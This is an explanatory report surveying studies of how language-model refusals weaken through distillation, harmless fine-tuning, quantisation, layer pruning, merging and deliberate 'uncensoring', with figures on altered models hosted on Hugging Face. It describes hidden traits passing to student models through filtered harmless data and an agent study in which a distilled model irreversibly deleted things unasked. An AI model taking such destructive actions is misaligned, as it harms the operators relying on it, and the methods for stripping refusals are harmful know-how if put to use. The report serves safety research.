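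Real distillation takes many training steps, and the theorem doesn't cover multi-step training. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested a longer run on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student learned only to match three spare outputs of the teacher on images of random noise, without seeing any digits or labels. It then classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. On average, its training steps pointed only very slightly in the direction that improved digit recognition. When the researchers removed that component, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

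Zhang and Chen found that transfer also weakened once the teacher had moved too far from the starting point it shared with the student. In another test, they gave a teacher a hidden fault in recognising clothes and trained the student to copy only its answers about digits. Small networks of a type common in image recognition passed on essentially none of the fault, because the digit answers barely reflected it.

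### How much of a weakened refusal tendency transfers

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on refusals, rather than on digits or cats, in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. Using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as teachers, they weakened each model's refusals to different degrees and had it answer harmless prompts from a pool of 1,000. They then trained fresh copies of the same model, the students, on those answers. A control student learned from the unmodified teacher's answers to the same kind of prompts. The researchers tested every model on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

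Their transfer ratio is the increase in the student's attack success rate, compared with the control student, divided by the increase in the teacher's, compared with the unmodified teacher. A ratio of 0 means none of the weakening passed to the student, and 1 means all of it did. The table leaves out their mildest setting, where the teachers changed too little for a reliable ratio.

| Weakening of the teacher | Llama teacher | Llama student | Llama ratio | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Qwen ratio |
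|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 2% | – | 4% | 6% | – |
| Slight | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The Llama students kept almost all their refusals until the teacher had lost nearly all of its own. The Qwen students showed about a third of the teacher's weakening, even when that weakening was slight. When the teacher was weakened most, a student trained only on answers to harmless prompts fulfilled 60 per cent of harmful requests.

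The control students lost hardly any of their refusals after harmless distillation, whereas Guo and colleagues found a much larger loss after 100 harmless examples. One likely reason is that each control student learned from answers written by an identical model, so the training had little to change. The loss of refusals may therefore depend on how much the new answers differ from what the student would have written anyway.

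The measurements are rough because they rely on 100 test requests and a single automated judge. At the strongest setting, 19 per cent of the Llama teacher's test replies were degenerate, so the 0.25 at the strong setting is the better estimate for Llama. More importantly, König and colleagues didn't test teachers with random disturbances unrelated to refusal, so part of the effect could come from general damage to the teacher. The answers were ordinary prose, so the students may simply have imitated a more compliant tone, which would be easier to explain than a hidden signal in numbers.

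### Models from different companies

In the cases that worry US officials, the teacher and student models usually come from different companies and don't share starting weights. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that anything transfers, but it doesn't rule transfer out.

Experiments mostly show a much weaker effect between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, a Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57 to 80 per cent of answers, compared with a few per cent for a Llama student. Before training, the Llama student had not named the cat in any of 1,000 answers, so some of the preference did transfer. Variants of one model are an intermediate case. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the internal pattern behind a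 trait carried over between two versions of OLMo-3, though more weakly for number sequences than for ordinary text.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examined separately the things two models can share, such as starting weights, training data and architecture. When students trained only on number sequences, an animal preference could pass between models that differed in all three, but usually weakly. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students had a stronger preference than any control student, with a median rise among them of 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14 per cent of students exceeded every control, with a median rise among them of 2.5 points.

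This difference largely disappeared when students had access to the teacher's probabilities. In that case, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's starting model, and the preference passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Most of their detailed experiments used very small models without any chat training, but the contrast between learning from probabilities and learning from text still matters for students of Claude, because they learn only from its text.

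The theory therefore predicts that another company's model will pick up few of Claude's refusals from harmless coding answers, and little of any hidden weakness Claude might have. The prediction is uncertain, because none of these cross-company experiments measured refusals, and coding answers carry more information than lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also cites experiments in which traits passed between model families through ordinary prose.

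Subliminal transfer is a more obvious concern for repackaged open-weight models, because many developers start from the same weights. Suppose a software firm uses an "uncensored" version of Qwen to write harmless customer-service examples, then trains a copy of the official Qwen model on them. The firm could read every example and find nothing wrong, yet its new model might still refuse fewer harmful requests.

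## Experiments on safety after distillation

Researchers have tested these predictions on a small scale by training students on a teacher's answers and counting how many harmful requests the students then fulfil. Most students became less safe, but the loss ranged from nothing measurable to 40 percentage points. Much of this variation comes from how safe the student was before training and how the researchers tested it afterwards.

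### A medical student with few refusals to lose

Jahan and Sun acted as an outsider with only paid access to a model. They sent 48,000 medical questions from public data sets to Meditron-7B, a model specialised in medicine, and used 25,000 of the answers to fine-tune Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has eight billion parameters. The questions were harmless, so the student model had no refusals to copy. Training took 16 hours on a single graphics processor, and the researchers put the cost at about $12.

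The researchers then wrote 50 harmful prompts, on subjects such as forged prescriptions and dangerous home surgery, and gave them to the teacher, the student and the untuned Llama. Llama Guard, an automated safety classifier, labelled 43 of the student's replies unsafe, compared with 33 of the teacher's and 23 of the untuned Llama's. The paper's abstract reports these results as 86, 66 and 46 per cent. For a larger test, the researchers had another model reword harmful prompts into 5,000 variants, and the gaps between the three models were smaller.

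| Model | Unsafe replies, 50 handwritten prompts | Unsafe replies, 5,000 generated prompts | Answered instead of declining, 50 handwritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 66% | 48.9% | 14% |
| Llama-3 8B before distillation | 46% | 47.7% | 78% |
| Llama-3 8B after distillation | 86% | 65.3% | 94% |

The student's safety deteriorated by about 18 points on the larger test, compared with 40 on the smaller one. It is still fairly clear that the student became less safe. On the handwritten prompts, its reply was labelled differently from the untuned Llama's in 22 cases, and the totals imply that the student's reply was the unsafe one in 21 of them.

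How safe the teacher was depends on the measure. Meditron declined 86 per cent of the handwritten prompts, yet Llama Guard labelled 66 per cent of its replies unsafe, so at least half of the replies must have been both counted as refusals and labelled unsafe. One published example suggests how this could happen. When asked how someone could fake a heart attack, Meditron replied that it was possible but unethical. That reply could count as a refusal or a failure, depending on how strict the grader is.

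The untuned Llama answered 78 per cent of the prompts before distillation, so it had few refusals to lose. By this count, 64 points of the 80-point gap between the finished student and its teacher come from refusals that never transferred, and the other 16 come from the loss of refusals the untuned model already had.

Jahan and Sun conclude that skills pass to the student while safety doesn't, but their evidence that skills pass is weak. They compared the models' answers to harmless questions using BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. The student scored 0.42 against the teacher, while the untuned Llama scored 0.50, so by this measure the training made Llama less like Meditron. A second measure put the student slightly closer to the teacher, at 0.35 compared with 0.32 for the untuned Llama. Their discussion section gives 0.54 as the student's similarity to its teacher,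 but their results section gives that number as its similarity to the untuned Llama. They also didn't check any of the answers for medical accuracy.

The student may not closely replicate Meditron, but it did give more unsafe replies than the untuned Llama, even when trained on little data. A version trained on only 1,000 harmless answers gave 34 unsafe replies to the 50 handwritten prompts, compared with 23 for the untuned Llama. With 10,000 answers the figure was 43, the same as the paper's headline result for 25,000.

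### Students that already refused

Budathoki and colleagues started from assistants that already refused most harmful requests, which makes any loss of safety easier to see. They paired a larger teacher with a smaller student from each of three model families: Llama 3 (8B and 3B), Gemma 2 (9B and 2B) and Qwen2.5 (7B and 3B). They trained the students on about 11,400 ordinary instructions with answers. The students could also learn from the teacher's output probabilities, which an outsider distilling Claude could not use.

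In the most damaging setting, the Llama student's attack success rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, rose from 12.18 to 39.75 per cent. The Gemma student's rate on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of unsafe request, rose from 16.04 to 51.36 per cent.

These are the largest increases in the study, and they come from different tests. The same Llama student's rate rose only from 26.72 to 30.86 per cent on SORRY-Bench, and the Gemma student's from 11.56 to 19.56 per cent on HarmBench. The Qwen student's rate rose by 13 percentage points on HarmBench and 5 on SORRY-Bench. On a third set, AdvBench, all three students still fulfilled fewer than 6 per cent of the requests. A single figure can therefore make the same student's loss of safety look severe or slight.

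Technical choices in the training also affect how much safety deteriorates. When the researchers changed the formula that compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's, the Llama student's HarmBench rate ended between 26 and 27 per cent instead of near 40, and Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate ended between 38 and 41 per cent instead of 51. Safety deteriorated in every version, but the size of the change cannot be assumed to hold for other models.

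### The format of the training examples

The study mainly concerns the special markers that an assistant's software puts around each user message to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Most users never see these markers. Developers can keep them in the training examples (chat format) or leave them out (plain format). The figures above come from chat-format training. After plain-format training, Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was only 19.18 per cent and Qwen's HarmBench rate barely changed, although Llama's HarmBench rate still reached 29.81 per cent.

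Budathoki and colleagues argue that the student's format is the main cause of the damage. To test this, they varied the formats of teacher and student separately for Llama and Gemma.

| Teacher's format | Student's format | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | No distillation | 12.18% | 16.04% |
| Plain | Plain | 29.81% | 19.18% |
| Chat | Plain | 11.44% | 16.90% |
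| Plain | Chat | 13.44% | 18.33% |
| Chat | Chat | 39.75% | 51.36% |

Most of the damage appears when both models use chat format, though for Llama a good deal also appears when neither does. A chat-format student with a plain-format teacher ended up close to where it began, and switching only the student from plain to chat format lowered both rates in the table. The same paper elsewhere attributes the damage to the matched chat setting. That explanation fits these results better than treating the student's format as the main cause.

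It isn't clear why mixing the formats protects the student. A student in one format may simply learn little from probabilities that the teacher produced in another, and so change less in every respect. The researchers report only attack success rates for the mixed settings, not how well those students learned their task, so the results can't confirm this explanation or rule it out.

The apparent safety of plain-format training also depends on the test. The main tests used chat format, the normal way to use these models. When the researchers repeated SORRY-Bench without the chat markers, the students trained in plain format did much worse than the original models. Gemma's rate rose from 20 per cent before distillation to 41 per cent after it, Llama's from 35 to 51, and Qwen's from 45 to 58. The HarmBench results were less consistent, and Llama's rate fell slightly.

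Plain-format training therefore seems to weaken refusals mostly in plain format, where a standard test won't detect the damage. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can choose either format. The students also learned less from plain-format training. Their average score on ordinary tasks in chat format rose to about 24 or 25, compared with 29 or 30 after chat-format training. Refusals in chat format may have weakened less partly because the students' chat behaviour changed less overall.

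### Students that saw refusals

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes an attempt to make distilled models safe by adding the teacher's refusals to the training file, which should work if missing refusals are the whole problem. The researchers sent OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three students on the replies. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages missing from the training file. The teacher fulfilled only 3.1 per cent of these test prompts.

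All three students did worse. The rate rose from 5.0 to 21.6 per cent for Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7 to 8.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5 to 13.9 per cent for Llama-3-8B, though the Llama increase could easily be chance. The students also got worse at school-level mathematics (Llama's accuracy fell from 70 to 63 per cent), so part of the problem may be general damage from narrow training.

Another possible explanation is the content of the replies. An automated grader classed 57 per cent of them as simple refusals and 33 per cent as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without giving harmful help. A small student may learn from boundary answers to engage with the subject without learning where to stop. Removing these answers from the file reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it, which supports this explanation.

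The six models DeepSeek distilled from R1 are another test of the same question, because their training data probably contained some refusals. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), of the telecoms company China Unicom, compared all six with assistants from the same Qwen and Llama lines. They used multiple-choice questions to test whether each model recognised risky content, and risky questions to see how it replied.

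| Student | Risks recognised: assistant | Risks recognised: student | Harmful replies: assistant | Harmful replies: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% | 54.4% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% | 66.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6% | 81.9% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 87.4% | 82.6% | 6.9% | 3.5% |
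| Average | 76.2% | 74.0% | 5.6% | 3.1% |

On average, the models' recognition of risks fell by 2.17 points and their refusal rate fell by about one point. But harmful replies also fell, from 5.58 to 3.13 per cent. The smallest model, built for mathematics, accounts for more than half of that improvement. The two models that started with no harmful replies began to give a few, so the averages combine weak models that improved with strong ones that got slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Llama 8B student improved because the training file taught it more Chinese, which has little to do with refusals.

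Another problem is that Zhang and colleagues compare the students with "Instruct" models, which already had assistant training. Yamaguchi and colleagues say that DeepSeek built the 8B Llama student from Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B Qwen student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which are the names of the versions without that training. If this is right, these two students had no assistant's refusals to lose, and any refusals they have probably came from R1. Zhang and colleagues' study would then be evidence that distillation can transfer refusals, at least partly, when the training file contains them.

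Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models at Huawei, with much less reassuring results for the same students. They found that DeepSeek's distilled models were consistently less safe than their base models and belonged to the three most vulnerable families. This comparison may have the same flaw, since the tests included the Instruct version of Llama 3.1.

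The two studies also measure different things. Li and colleagues ranked models by their worst result across ordinary prompts and several attacks, some of which supply the first words of the model's reply. They counted a reply as unsafe if the model's reasoning contained harmful material, even when the final answer did not. A student could easily give few harmful answers to direct questions in Chinese and still do badly on this test.

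DeepSeek's distilled models may be especially sensitive to an attacker who supplies their first words, because the opening sentence of their reasoning can decide whether they refuse. In one example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, about identity theft, the distilled Llama model refused in all 15 runs when that sentence noted that "someone is asking me" for help. When it began "I'm trying to figure out" how someone might do it, the model complied almost every time. Most requests won't depend on one sentence in this way, but for those that do, the result of a test that asks each question only once is partly due to chance.

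### A destructive habit that survived a filter

All of these tests concern harmful requests. An operator who gives an AI agent routine work worries instead that the agent will do something destructive without being asked. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether a student model can learn this kind of behaviour from harmless examples.

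They first trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher to habitually delete things, using 150 tasks where deletion was the right answer. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless jobs such as listing directories and generating reports. The researchers threw out every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns for words like "delete", "remove" and "wipe", then trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans.

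The test consisted of 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account that had broken the terms of service, in which the agent could delete something or take a milder step like archiving it. Over 1,500 trials, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original Llama.

Part of this increase did not come from the teacher's habit. A control student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks still reached 16.4 per cent. A second control, whose teacher was trained on the same 150 tasks but with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one, reached 6.9 per cent. Dang and colleagues' explanation is that the plans were very short, so all the students learned to commit to one action immediately, and sometimes that action was destructive.

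They therefore ran a more realistic version, in which the agent could look things up before acting and its actions took effect. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 6.4 per cent for the original Llama and 5.4 and 11.2 per cent for the controls. This is better evidence that the habit itself had passed to the student.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs of the student produced rates of 59.8, 37.8 and 8.8 per cent in the first test. A second filter, a language model that read every remaining plan, removed only one of 1,200. Retraining without that plan raised the rate in the lowest run from 8.8 to 27.8 per cent, a change that reflects noise in the experiment more than the effect of the plan. The effects are also smaller than those Dang and colleagues first reported, which came from a test with only 20 tasks.

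How the habit passes from teacher to student is unknown. It could be a form of subliminal learning, since both began as the same model. The student may also have learned from which tasks survived the filter, because the filter removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the controls'. That can't be the whole explanation, because the habit also passed between larger models whose plans mostly survived the filter.

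When the same Llama taught a Qwen model from another company, the destructive rate rose only from 16.2 to 25.5 per cent, and in one of the three runs it fell to 3.6 per cent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a student model might learn from Claude, especially because the researchers deliberately gave the teacher its habit.

When the instructions explicitly forbade destruction, the student models obeyed at least 97 per cent of the time in nearly every setting. Operators are better protected when they state a limit explicitly than when they only imply it.

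### Why the losses differ

Student models that are safer before distillation have more room to get worse, and in several of these experiments the safest student declined the most. Among the models that Budathoki and colleagues tested on SORRY-Bench, Gemma had the lowest attack success rate before distillation and the highest afterward. The DeepSeek students in the Chinese tests show a similar pattern.

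But a low attack success rate before distillation is, by itself, a poor predictor of the rate afterward. In the experiment with o1-mini's replies, Gemma and Qwen started within a point of each other and finished 13 points apart. The same small model, Gemma-2-2B, lost the most safety both there and on SORRY-Bench, even though one training file was full of refusals and the other contained everyday instructions. How firmly the original developer trained the model to refuse may matter as much as what the new file contains, and the attack success rate before distillation doesn't show how firm that training was.

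The training file still matters. The results of König and colleagues suggested that answers unlike the student model's own may do the most damage to safety. Jahan and Sun's student learned from another developer's specialised model, whose style was probably unfamiliar to it. Nobody has varied how much the teacher's answers differ from the student's while holding everything else constant, so the importance of this difference is a guess.

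Few of the experiments can separate the effect of distillation from the effect of further training of any kind. In the first test by Dang and colleagues, even a teacher with no destructive habit produced 15 points of the 34-point increase. Jahan and Sun had no comparable control, so their Llama might have become just as unsafe after fine-tuning on medical answers written by doctors instead of by another model.

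Finally, Llama Guard, GPT-4o and the graders built for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench each use a different standard for what counts as unsafe, so it is not sound to compare one study's 86 per cent with another's 40 per cent. A before-and-after comparison within one test is reasonably sound, because the same grader marks both replies.

### From small students to frontier models

Most student models in these experiments have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion. Many are also assistants from 2024. The researchers mostly used LoRA, which saves computing power by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. They trained on thousands of examples, while the accused Chinese laboratories collected millions of exchanges. Budathoki and colleagues expect training all the weights to do similar damage, but they didn't test it. They also didn't test code or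 mathematics, which the laboratories wanted most.

The limited evidence on size doesn't suggest that larger students are immune. The o1-mini study also tested larger students, and attack success rates rose by 8.4 percentage points for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 6.8 points for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but by less than one point for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. Dang and colleagues found that a destructive habit passed between copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, raising its rate from 6.6 to 22.8 per cent. That is about half the increase they saw in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, though the two models also come from different families.

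Across their 32 models, Li and colleagues found that reasoning ability and training methods mattered more for safety than the number of parameters. A stronger teacher doesn't solve the problem either. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a study of students that learn to reason about safety from a teacher, reports that the safety gap between teacher and student doesn't strictly follow the teacher's capability. It traces some of the students' unsafe behaviour to the models they were built on.

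Experiments on small student models therefore show that a developer can weaken a model's refusals using only harmless answers, and that a student can be unsafe even when its teacher is safe. They can't provide an attack success rate for a frontier-scale model that has learned from Claude, and they offer little evidence of how much useful help an attacker would get.

The experiments are also limited because most of the researchers tested their student models straight after distillation, without the further safety training that a commercial developer might add. A distilled model's refusals depend partly on whether its developer adds that training, and researchers can't predict that from a laboratory experiment.

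## Fine-tuning, compression and deliberate removal of refusals

The usual ways of altering an open-weight model weaken its refusals by very different amounts. Light compression changes little, but some 4-bit formats and the deletion of whole layers can remove half of a model's refusals or more. Fine-tuning on harmless data is the least predictable, because it leaves refusals almost intact in some models and severely weakens them in others. Deliberate removal usually works. Models altered this way fulfilled 80 per cent of harmful requests on average in one test, and some fulfilled every request in other tests.

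### Harmless fine-tuning

In October 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless and the user means no harm. Researchers have since found the same effect in newer models. Guo and colleagues note that the attack success rate sometimes reaches its maximum after as few as 100 examples.

Even harmless training data can make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, though the decline was smaller than after training on openly harmful data.

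Telephone companies have reason to fine-tune a model because general assistants know little about their equipment and standards. *SafeCOMM* (2025) examines models adapted to telecoms either by training on questions and answers or by continuing the model's original training on plain telecoms text. Both methods can weaken refusals by accident. The study suggests that the new training may overwrite the parts of the model that produce refusals, or bring back unsafe material that the model absorbed before its safety training. For a telecoms operator, this matters most if outsiders can reach the model, for example through a customer-service chatbot.

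The effect isn't inevitable, since the control students of König and colleagues kept nearly all their refusals.

### Storing weights with fewer bits

Quantisation stores each weight less precisely to save memory. A weight can take 65,536 values at 16 bits but only 16 at 4 bits, so the software rounds each weight to a nearby permitted value. A model with 8 billion weights shrinks from about 16 gigabytes to a little over 4, small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop.

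*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six small models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, in up to eight compressed formats each. The first six formats in the table are from the GGUF family, which is widely used to run models on personal computers. AWQ and GPTQ are two other common compression methods. The third column gives the largest change in any model's refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declines. Another AI model judged whether each request was declined. The last column gives the number of models that failed Kadadekar's safety checks.

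| Format | Approximate bits per weight | Largest change in refusal rate (points) | Models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 2.6 | 0 of 4 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 of 6 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 2.7 | 0 of 6 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 2.7 | 1 of 6 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 8.2 | 1 of 6 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 16.4 | 3 of 6 |
| AWQ | 4 | 56.8 | 4 of 5 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 51.4 | 5 of 6 |

Compression to 5 bits or more had little effect. At 4 bits, the effect depended on the method, with the largest change under 3 points for the GGUF format and over 50 for AWQ and GPTQ. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a label such as "4-bit" about whether a compressed model still refuses.

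On a separate, more direct count of refusals, the smallest model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, had the largest drop, at 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ. The 3-billion-parameter version dropped 23 and 21 points, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model dropped 16 and 12. Compression may reduce refusals less in larger models, but three models from two companies are too few to establish that.

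A company that checked only the text quality of its compressed models would have missed most of this damage. In nine of the model-format pairs, a common measure of text quality held steady or improved while refusals fell by more than 10 points. Seven of those nine used AWQ or GPTQ.

The quality score of the 1-billion-parameter Llama rose by more than 8 points under both AWQ and GPTQ, which is suspicious because rounding a model's weights shouldn't improve its writing. Something else may also have changed, such as the software or the prompt format, and Budathoki and colleagues found that prompt format alone can shift refusal rates considerably. The collapse itself doesn't seem to be a grading error, because a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 of the test items without overturning any of the dangerous cases.

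Kadadekar also found no reliable warning sign inside the compressed models. The internal pattern associated with refusal was almost identical before and after compression, even in models that had stopped refusing. The wording of the replies was more informative, because damaged models began their refusals in more varied ways and took longer to refuse. This fits the earlier finding that refusals depend heavily on the first few words.

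Compression can also make a model more likely to refuse. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites work from 2024 that found this effect in some models and found that moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness.

An operator can compress the model's cache instead of its weights. The cache holds intermediate results for the text read so far, and in long conversations it takes up a lot of memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives refusal rates on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, so a higher rate is safer.

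| Model | Uncompressed | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 36.2% | 38.4% | 35.9% | 6.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |

Refusal rates barely change down to 4 bits but collapse at 2 bits. Even a steady rate can hide changes in which requests the model refuses. Without compression, Mixtral refused 120 of the 320 requests. With a 4-bit cache it refused 123, but it complied with 19 of the original 120 and refused 22 others that it had previously answered. Someone who tested the downloaded weights would have no warning of these changes, because the operator chooses the cache setting when running the model.

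### Deleting layers

Pruning deletes some of a model's weights. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, deleted whole layers from four small assistants with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They removed 2 of the 16 layers from a Llama model, for instance, and 7 of the 28 from a Qwen model. The four assistants refused between 66 and 97 per cent of unsafe requests before pruning, and between 29 and 51 per cent afterwards.

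This is severe, but the pruned models were also nearly useless, keeping at most 7 per cent of their original scores in mathematics and in calling other software. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a typical refusal phrase near the start, so gibberish would not count as a refusal. They didn't check whether replies not counted as refusals gave any harmful help.

Developers would not release a model this damaged by pruning, so they first retrain it briefly. The data they use determines how often the model then refuses requests. When Dhoka and colleagues divided the retraining data equally among six types, one of them about safety, the Qwen model again refused nearly all unsafe requests. An automatic planner, which chose the mixture with the highest predicted overall recovery, included no safety data. The resulting model refused only 50 per cent of unsafe requests,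 compared with 97 per cent before pruning.

The planner's version also refused only 6 per cent of harmless requests in the test, compared with 51 per cent for the original Qwen. The study's combined safety score averages how often a model refuses unsafe requests and how often it answers harmless ones. The planner's version retained 99 per cent of the original's score, while the version that refused far more unsafe requests retained 96 per cent. A developer who looked only at the combined score would have picked the model that refused half as many unsafe requests.

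### Merging

Merging combines the weights of related models without further training. The simplest method is a weighted average. Another is to calculate how fine-tuning changed each model's weights from their common starting point, then add those changes together.

When models are merged, larger weight changes can override smaller ones. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), researchers merged a model tuned to refuse with one tuned for a classification task. Every merged model kept refusing, and most of the classification skill disappeared. The refusal training had changed the weights of each layer four to five times as much as the classification training had. Merging with a model that someone had altered heavily to comply could presumably override refusals instead. The paper cites a 2024 experiment in which merging safe models with an unsafe one compromised safety.

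Averaging an assistant with the raw model it came from weakens its safety training more predictably. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes such mixtures for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their safety scores on a test of toxic language fell, then levelled off near those of the raw models, between roughly 43 and 60 per cent. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60 and 62 per cent.

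The researchers conclude that merging adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the raw model. This argument is only partly convincing. The knowledge test measures what a model knows, which merging was never likely to increase. A raw model is also awkward to use because it continues text instead of following instructions, so a merged model that still follows instructions but refuses less could be more useful to an attacker than either original model.

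Merging can also repair safety. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that reverse the damage from fine-tuning by merging safer weights back in. It recommends running new tests on every merged model, since a merged model may be safe at some levels of ability and unsafe at others.

### How many altered models exist

Unlike the people in these experiments, some people set out to produce a model that complies with harmful requests. Anyone with an open-weight model's files can remove its refusals cheaply. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) is the largest study of the resulting models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. By 9 September 2025, it had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads.

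The total is only approximate. The author searched for labels such as "uncensored", but also for "roleplay", which many people use for models meant only for storytelling. Many repositories hold the same altered model in another file format, and a single account had 1,593 of them. However, a keyword search misses any model whose maker doesn't advertise the change. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of altered models in cybercrime, calls finding these models on a large scale the biggest barrier to research.

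Later counts are lower than the one from September 2025 because they used narrower searches, so they don't suggest that the number of models has fallen. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported at the end of May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. This tenfold increase is a better guide to the trend than a comparison with the September 2025 count. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored".

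Download figures also need careful reading, because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Someone who starts a fresh cloud machine each morning may download the same model every day. The developer of one popular removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to make over 3,500 models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. The Irish Times' reprint of the story, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, attributes that count to the developer. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads by September 2025, almost as many as the 8,608 altered repositories together.

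The figures also do not show what people do with the models. NPR's examples include pornography and a claim by someone in a pro-ISIS chat room to have used an uncensored model to research explosives. Police can use such models to simulate attacks, and security researchers can use them to test defences. Because the models run on private machines, nobody can say how common each use is.

### How altered models respond to harmful requests

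*Uncensored AI in the Wild* also reports a test of 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe prompts. On average, the altered models fulfilled at least part of the request in 80.0 per cent of cases, compared with 19.2 per cent for the unaltered ones. For requests such as writing a phishing script, the rate rose from practically zero to more than 75 per cent.

The two groups are not the same models before and after alteration, so the gap of about 60 points is only an estimate of what the alterations did. One of the unaltered models, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, fulfilled 39 per cent of the prompts. Without it, the unaltered average would be about 14 per cent. Some of the prompts ask for things that Chinese rules on social stability forbid, and a model that answers those does not necessarily help a criminal.

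The grading, at least, seems sound. GPT-5 labelled the replies, and on a sample of 300 it agreed with the author 99.7 per cent of the time about whether the model had complied. Llama 3.3 agreed only 68 per cent of the time, so a study with a weaker judge could have produced a very different figure.

A model that often refused requests before alteration could still comply readily afterwards. The unaltered Qwen models refused most often, yet altered Qwen models were among the most compliant. The most compliant model tested was a merge that included another altered model, and it refused less often than that model. Model size had no consistent effect on compliance, although the help a small model gives may be less useful.

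In July 2026 the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot test of how 27 models responded to requests for help with terrorist activity. Two of them were open-weight models that third parties had altered, and these complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Across all 27 models, including these two, 57 per cent of replies were full refusals. The organisation asked each question only once and used no jailbreaks, so the results for unaltered models probably understate what a persistent user could obtain.

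The tests the Financial Times reported in May are closer to a demonstration than a measurement. The newspaper worked with Alice, a company that sells safety evaluations to AI developers and so benefits from concern about unsafe models. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded room and wrote code to steal credit card details. The newspaper itself also removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3, which then answered questions about a poison that the original model had declined to answer.

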